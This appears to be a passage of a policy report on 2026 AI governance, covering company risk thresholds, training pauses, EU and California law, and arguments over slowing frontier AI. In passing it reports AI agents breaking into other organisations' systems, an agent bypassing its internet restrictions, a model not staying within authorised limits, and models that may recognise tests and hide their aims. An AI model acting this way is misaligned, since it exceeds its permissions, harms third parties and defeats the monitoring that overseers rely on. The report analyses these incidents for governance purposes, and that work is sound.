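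It helps that the trigger can act on expectations, because one that requires proof is likely to fire late. The evidence still arrived slowly. METR's finding that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later. By then, Anthropic had trained two newer models, according to The Indian Express. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company also admitted in an earlier filing that it had not always noticed a sharp acceleration at once and might miss one in future.

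Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin for such delays. Its tests were meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in effective compute between a warning sign and the dangerous level. The company dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to set one precisely. It had also found that one set of its tests had not been designed to establish the margin.

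With ninefold annual growth, a sixfold margin would last about ten months. If progress were twice as fast, it would last about five. Anthropic now publishes its risk reports every three to six months, so at the faster rate the longest permitted gap would use up the entire margin. An imprecise margin would still have been better than none, because the company could have widened it to allow for its doubts.

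### Was the response ready?

Crossing the threshold does not by itself stop work at Anthropic. The company's plan calls for much stronger security, comprehensive logs of AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and better ways to find weaknesses in its safeguards. If a risk report covering a highly capable model omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the nearly complete version and comment publicly.

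Some of this was ready when Anthropic declared the threshold met. The company had aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, five weeks before the declaration.

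Security was less complete. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that by the end of November the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems and was moving over 100 more employees to safety work. Amodei argued that the number of problems was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. He may be right, and finding the problems is a success for the tools. But the company had probably not finished preparing for the threshold when it declared it met, since it was still adding so many people afterward.

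Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the precautions are adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve. The trust also approves the outside reviewers and can ask for extra reviews. An annual outside check covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. The board can also change the policy, with changes taking effect the day they are published.

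### What caused the pauses of 2026?

Five decisions in the second half of 2026 show how far companies relied on their published thresholds.

| Decision | What prompted it | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts work on GPT-6 Astra (August) | A published threshold | OpenAI began a limited release on 3 September |
| OpenAI pauses part of its training (August) | An attack by its AI agents in July | Two weeks passed, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
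| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models (September) | Further incidents | OpenAI becoming confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Internal test results | Still shelved when reported |
| Anthropic postpones its next model and pauses releases (November) | The company's discretion | Training planned for January, with a further delay possible |

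Only the first decision clearly followed from a threshold. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) records that it confirmed the designation on 1 September. It began the release two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks.

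OpenAI acted on a doubt instead of waiting for proof, which is how an early trigger should work. But the warning came more than three weeks after its agents' attack on another company. OpenAI also decided for itself that the model had reached the Critical level and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, about seven months before the Critical designation. If the safeguards for Critical take longer than that to build, work on them has to start as soon as a model reaches High.

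Incidents caused the training pauses, although accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an agent that got around its internet restrictions during training on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in the summer. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments and some outside tests for several weeks in the summer, after disclosing that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

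An incident is easy to observe and hard to ignore, so it can prompt action that a disputed measurement cannot, but precautions that follow an incident come too late to prevent it. OpenAI's condition for ending the September pause was its own confidence, which outsiders cannot check. A stated test, such as a month of trials in which no agent left its permitted area, would have let outsiders judge whether the company resumed too soon. In August, after the first pause, Axios reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules.

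OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's April 2025 framework has no High or Critical level for this kind of failure, so its published thresholds did not require the company to shelve the model. Someone less cautious could have gone ahead without breaching them.

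Anthropic's case is harder to classify. Twenty days after declaring its threshold met, the company announced that it had postponed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei insisted that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay.

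The policy's duty to delay probably did not apply. Amodei noted that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor would soon have a similar model. It would also need strong evidence about every such competitor's precautions. The delay is good evidence that a company can slow down without being required to, which supports Anthropic's side of the argument about version 3.0. But nobody could have predicted the delay from the policy, and the company can end it without meeting a published condition. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

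One of the experiments is a 14-day wait before researchers may use a new model to develop the next one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, that length grows by about 9% in two weeks and 30% in six weeks. A short wait is therefore useful only if testers can find a serious problem in that time. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, although a check on a single model could be quicker.

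### Which parts of the laws respond to evidence?

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal trigger for the most capable models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

Training compute is a measurable and timely trigger because a developer can calculate it before training begins, so the trigger can fire before anyone knows what the model can do. But it measures the size of the project rather than its danger. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, points out that recent gains have also come from work done after initial training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A rule based only on training scale will miss some of these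 gains.

What a fixed compute threshold covers also changes over time. If better algorithms made each calculation three times as useful every year, a model trained just under the threshold two years from now would be as capable as one trained with nine times as much computing today. Meanwhile, cheaper computing would bring more models over the threshold, including some that are not near the frontier.

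The AI Act lets officials tighten or relax the rule in response to evidence. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, designate a dangerous model that falls below it, or accept a developer's argument that a model above it is not a systemic risk. A developer can ask for a new assessment six months after its model is designated.

| Rule | Officials or companies can change | Only legislators can change |
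|---|---|---|
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | The compute threshold and which models it covers | The main duties |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | The list of high-risk uses | The starting dates |
| California's law on advanced AI | A company's own safety framework | The compute and revenue thresholds, and the duties |

The Commission can now require developers to restrict or withdraw a model, as well as fine them. No company framework gives outsiders such strong powers, but the Commission's small evaluation unit has to find a problem before the Commission can respond to it.

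Legislators gave up an evidence-based trigger when they postponed the high-risk duties. In 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties start once it had confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, or by final deadlines if the support came late. Legislators turned those deadlines into fixed starting dates. This gave companies certainty and removed a way for officials to prolong the delay. But the duties will now start on those dates even if the standards aren't ready, and no sooner if the standards are finished early.

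California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A state agency must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them, so the review serves as a signpost but doesn't trigger changes automatically. New York's RAISE Act also has no stricter stages that take effect when capabilities grow.

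California makes one kind of company commitment enforceable. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important changes to it. A promise to delay a dangerous model could have legal force if the company put it in that framework. Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin complains that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal use of models, where the risks from automated research would first appear. If he is right, Anthropic's most important trigger is not in the framework that California can enforce.

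Neither the EU's AI law nor California's lapses if the feared harms don't appear. Both impose duties early without a dependable way to end them, because legislators would have to repeal or amend those duties.

Xavier proposes a more responsive design for public bodies that use AI. An agency would decide in advance which new capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically trigger tighter access, an independent review or suspension, and would reconsider its rules every three or six months. The rules would have to remain usable whether AI progress slowed, continued or accelerated. Nobody has tested the proposal, but it suits public bodies because they can reverse a suspension. After a false alarm, a tax office can go back to its old procedure and switch the AI tool on again the following week, provided it has kept staff who know how to do the work.

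## Can AI governance stay flexible amid rivalry and irreversible steps?

People who agree that today's AI rules respond poorly to evidence disagree about how to fix them. Some want governments to stop the most dangerous work now, and others want them to regulate as little as possible. A middle group would have them prepare now and tighten the rules when the evidence justifies it.

### Three positions

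Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for strict early action in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) built with present methods would pursue goals its makers did not choose, and would kill everyone. Engineers usually improve a design by studying its failures, but on this view nobody would survive the first failure. Because they think waiting for a trigger is too risky, they propose an international treaty to halt the race to build superintelligence everywhere and put large collections of AI chips under supervision. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

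The American government favours restraint in regulating AI. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But Ferguson and President Trump promise to enforce existing laws strictly, and Ferguson has opened an investigation into several AI companies.

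In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps similarly argues that the main danger is a long period in which rival states cannot tell how close the others are to AGI. A faster and more open race might then be safer than a slow one. This counts against any domestic rule that prolongs the transition, though not against every domestic rule.

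Advocates of staged hedging want to be able to slow down later without committing to it today. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the United States "create option value" by preparing with China to verify a future agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about controlling AI agents from the weak models of the time. He argues that they could now use the extra time well. As in the real-options example, waiting is valuable only if the people who wait will learn from it.

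The positions part over four questions.

| Question | Strict early action | Restraint | Staged hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a usable warning come? | We cannot count on it | Existing law can deal with harms as they appear | Often, if people look for it |
| What does delay cost? | Little beside extinction | Lost benefits and a lost lead | Enough to need a reason |
| Can legislators repeal a rule? | Easy repeal would be a weakness | Companies that gain from it will defend it | Yes, with planning |
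| Would rivals follow? | A treaty must make them | They would overtake | Perhaps, if each can check the other |

### How likely is a usable warning?

Suppose dangerous AI has a 10% chance of arriving. Strict rules cost 30 and prevent the harm. Preparing costs 6, and tightening after a warning costs another 24. If the danger comes without a warning, the government does not tighten and suffers the full loss L. Let w be the chance that a dangerous system gives a warning in time. The expected cost of preparing is

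6 + 0.1 × [24w + L(1 − w)].

| Loss L | Chance of warning above which preparing costs less than strict rules |
|---|---|
| 100 | Any |
| 1,000 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Someone who expects the worst loss would need to be nearly certain of a warning before choosing to wait, so the strict conclusion follows from its premises. The evidence on those premises is mixed.

AI systems have misbehaved in visible ways before becoming capable of catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, and Amodei treats it as a warning. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. In a milder case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on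 the Beat’*.

Warnings may become rarer as they become more important. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that OpenAI has found its models get harder to monitor as they grow more capable. A system that can recognise a test and hide its aims could pass the test.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used Yudkowsky and Soares's argument as an extreme case to test a way of judging whether officials understand a safety decision. They note that people can rely on direct measurements of the system when uncertainty is low, but may have only structural and theoretical arguments when it is very high. Experiments on current models are therefore unlikely to settle the dispute about superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues add that knowing a very advanced AI cannot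 be understood may itself be useful. It could serve as a trigger for developers to stop, without waiting for an accident, once they could no longer explain or monitor what their systems were doing.

Staged governance therefore looks more reliable against misuse and cyberattacks, which tend to leave victims and traces, than against an AI system that hides its capabilities.

### What would delay cost, and could legislators undo it?

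Delay also harms people who would have benefited from AI sooner. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose advanced AI would bring 50 units of benefit a year and a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much each year would reduce it.

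Kreps's worry about a drawn-out race depends on whether a fast one would be open. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection, argues that competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. The editors ask whether it also makes them less transparent. Partly for commercial reasons, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most informative. This suggests that competition does reduce transparency, so a fast race may not be open.

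The fear that early rules will entrench the leading companies rests on those companies' incentives. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports a complaint by Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that rules aimed at laboratories with many lawyers would let those laboratories write the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts the same companies but draws the opposite lesson. He observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Both suspicions are reasonable, but the AI laws are too new for their effect on competition to be known. A size threshold, such as California's $500 million in revenue, spares small companies the heaviest duties, though a growing company becomes subject to them just as it becomes a serious rival.

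A policy can also be flexible in only one direction. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants any federal law to be a floor that states can exceed. States could then tighten rules in response to new evidence of danger without waiting for Congress, but they could not loosen the federal rule if evidence showed it was too strict.

Relying on existing law avoids the problem of repealing a new statute, but it works poorly for the largest harms. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion in damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

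### Would rivals follow or overtake?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges the assumption that China would keep its pace and take the lead if American AI slowed down. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. They stay that close partly through "drafting", a cycling term for the help that followers get from a leader. Chinese companies train on American models' answers (distillation), buy last year's training data cheaply and copy methods that others have proved. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help.

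The estimate starts from computing power. IFP reckons that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much of it as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers 6.5 of those. If each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time, then the lead before distillation, with R times as much computing power, is

13 × log R / log 16 months.

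Halving American computing power would reduce R to 8 and this lead to 9.75 months. If distillation still recovered 6.5 months, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about three. Cutting computing power by three-quarters would erase it. This rough calculation fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on computing would shrink the lead without necessarily eliminating it, but it also shows that severe limits would eliminate it.

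Holding finished models back from the public for longer might reduce the American lead even less, since Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy. But the evidence about this kind of copying, known as distillation, is thin. Anthropic says its new protections may have cut the data that others harvest from its models by 90 to 99%. If the reduction lasts, an American slowdown would slow China less, though the United States would begin it with a longer lead.

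None of this shows that China would choose to slow down. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". But leading American companies have closer rivals at home. By Amodei's account, they are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google was hardly slowing down, though it had no example from Anthropic to follow yet, since Anthropic announced its own delay only on 30 November. A law that bound every American company would remove the pressure from these nearest competitors without an agreement with China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue for starting with domestic rules partly because weaker American models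 would leave Chinese companies less to copy or steal.

### Which AI decisions can people undo?

A staged plan needs different standards of evidence for different steps, because some are much easier to take back than others.

| Decision | How people could undo it | What they could not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a training run | Restart from the last saved version | Time, and perhaps a lead |
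| Offering a model only through the developer's own servers | Switch off access | Whatever others have already copied from its answers |
| Building a data centre | Shut it down or limit what it runs | Most of the construction cost |
| Passing a statute | Pass another | Money spent on compliance, and the years before repeal |
| Publishing a model's weights | Not possible once others hold copies | Control over who uses the model |

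The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Publishing them helps independent researchers and small companies, but a developer who later finds a danger cannot recall the copies. Access through a developer's servers is not fully reversible either. ChinaTalk describes a campaign in which one Chinese company gathered 151 million exchanges with a model, enough to copy some of its skills. Data centres are physically easy to switch off, but the investors who paid for them will resist, which is another example of the entrenchment Collingridge described.

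Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of failing to act on a real danger. Acting is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above

F / (F + M).

If missing a danger does 99 units of harm and a needless pause does 1, a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify pausing. If a needless permanent ban would also do 99 units of harm, the chance of danger must be above 50% to justify a ban. Officials can therefore pause a training run on weak evidence. But a developer who wants to publish weights bears the burden of proof and should have strong evidence of safety first.

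### When does flexibility weaken a commitment?

A rule that is easy to relax also gives companies a reason to wait it out. Suppose safeguards cost a company 10, and the fine for not having them is 4 a year. If the company expects the rule to last five years, it will install them, because the fines would total 20. If it expects repeal after two years, it will pay 8 in fines and lobby for repeal. A guaranteed minimum term of three years would restore the incentive to install them, since the fines would total 12. Legislators can keep the power to relax a rule but promise not to use it before a certain date or without certain evidence.

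Rivals considering a joint pause have a harder version of this problem. Suppose two of them each gain 10 if both pause and nothing if both race. A rival that secretly continues gains P if nobody finds out. If inspectors catch it in time, both go back to racing. With a chance d of detection, cheating is worth P(1 − d) on average, so each side has reason to keep its promise only when

d ≥ 1 − 10/P.

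Inspectors need to catch one cheat in three when P is 15, and nine in ten when P is 100. Without inspectors, d is zero and both sides do better by cheating, whatever they have signed. Inspection methods and access agreements take time to prepare, so governments that start only when they need a pause will not have one they can trust. Politicians are also slow to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

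Arms control offers limited help. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology is confined to a narrow field and its facilities are visible, but military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel with common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to make military systems recognisable. That might reduce the fear of a surprise attack, but it would not reveal whether a laboratory had secretly kept training during a pause.

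### Attempts to keep the option open

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller start from the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They think an all-out race driven by that belief is a serious danger to the United States. Their Rideout strategy would make the country's AI systems and industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled military threats. It draws on the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

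Frelinger and Mueller say explicitly that Rideout is not a strategy for restricting the pace of AI. It could still make a pause easier. If a country can withstand whatever its rival builds, the prize for cheating, P, is smaller, and a less thorough inspection system is enough. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines the two ideas more directly, proposing mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

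Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives an economic reason for the same investment. He expects AI accidents to become a normal feature of complex systems, so a country that handles them well could overtake one that adopted AI first. For example, if both countries gain 100 a year from AI, but the leader loses 40 to accidents and a follower that starts two years later loses only 15, the follower's total is higher about seven years after the leader started. This resilience is a good hedge across the middle range of futures Jackson considers, but it offers no protection in Yudkowsky and Soares's future, where nobody recovers from the first failure.

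In July 2026, 1,386 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the tools for deliberately slowing the whole field did not exist. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Because the request is for tools and not for a slowdown, people who disagree about the danger can support it. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, cautioned that the plan works only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse. The statement sets no trigger for using the tools, so its signatories could still disagree about when to use them.

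In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as banks sometimes do with resident supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. The order is sensible because the first step makes it possible to check the others. But Amodei concedes that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support, and thezvi reports that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised because they want to protect trade secrets.

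The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, addresses some of the same issues. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page agreement under which each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, hires an outside auditor and gives a board committee oversight. The accord does not limit the pace of development and has no means of enforcement, but its audits could produce some of the information needed for a later slowdown.

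That month the United States and China also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* notes that Trump and Xi agreed on the need for safeguards. A hotline can keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither side can use it to find out what the other is training, so IFP wants the two governments to also use their AI dialogue to prepare verification.

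### What has followed since October 2026

The American government has moved towards gathering better information about AI rather than limiting it. On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk, but he did not want to hold developers back. Mandatory reports would help every later stage of regulation with little burden, and officials could easily drop the requirement if the reports proved useless.

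The companies' written proposals went further. La Nación reports that on 30 November Amodei published principles for a law that would let an agency block the training or release of models that passed set thresholds without adequate safeguards. He still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. At each threshold, developers would have to show adequate safeguards, beginning with evidence that people can still monitor the models.

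OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and N is the number of words. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. The measure is cheap and continuous, which suits a trigger. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI also calculates its figures with private code, so nobody outside can confirm them, and its proposal names neither a verifier nor a penalty.

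On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories and set the first deadlines. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have their board committees meet by the end of January. Outsiders can use these dates to check whether the companies have kept their promises, but can't tell from them what would happen if an auditor found a model unsafe. Trump maintains that nobody can put a brake on AI development, iDNES.cz reports.
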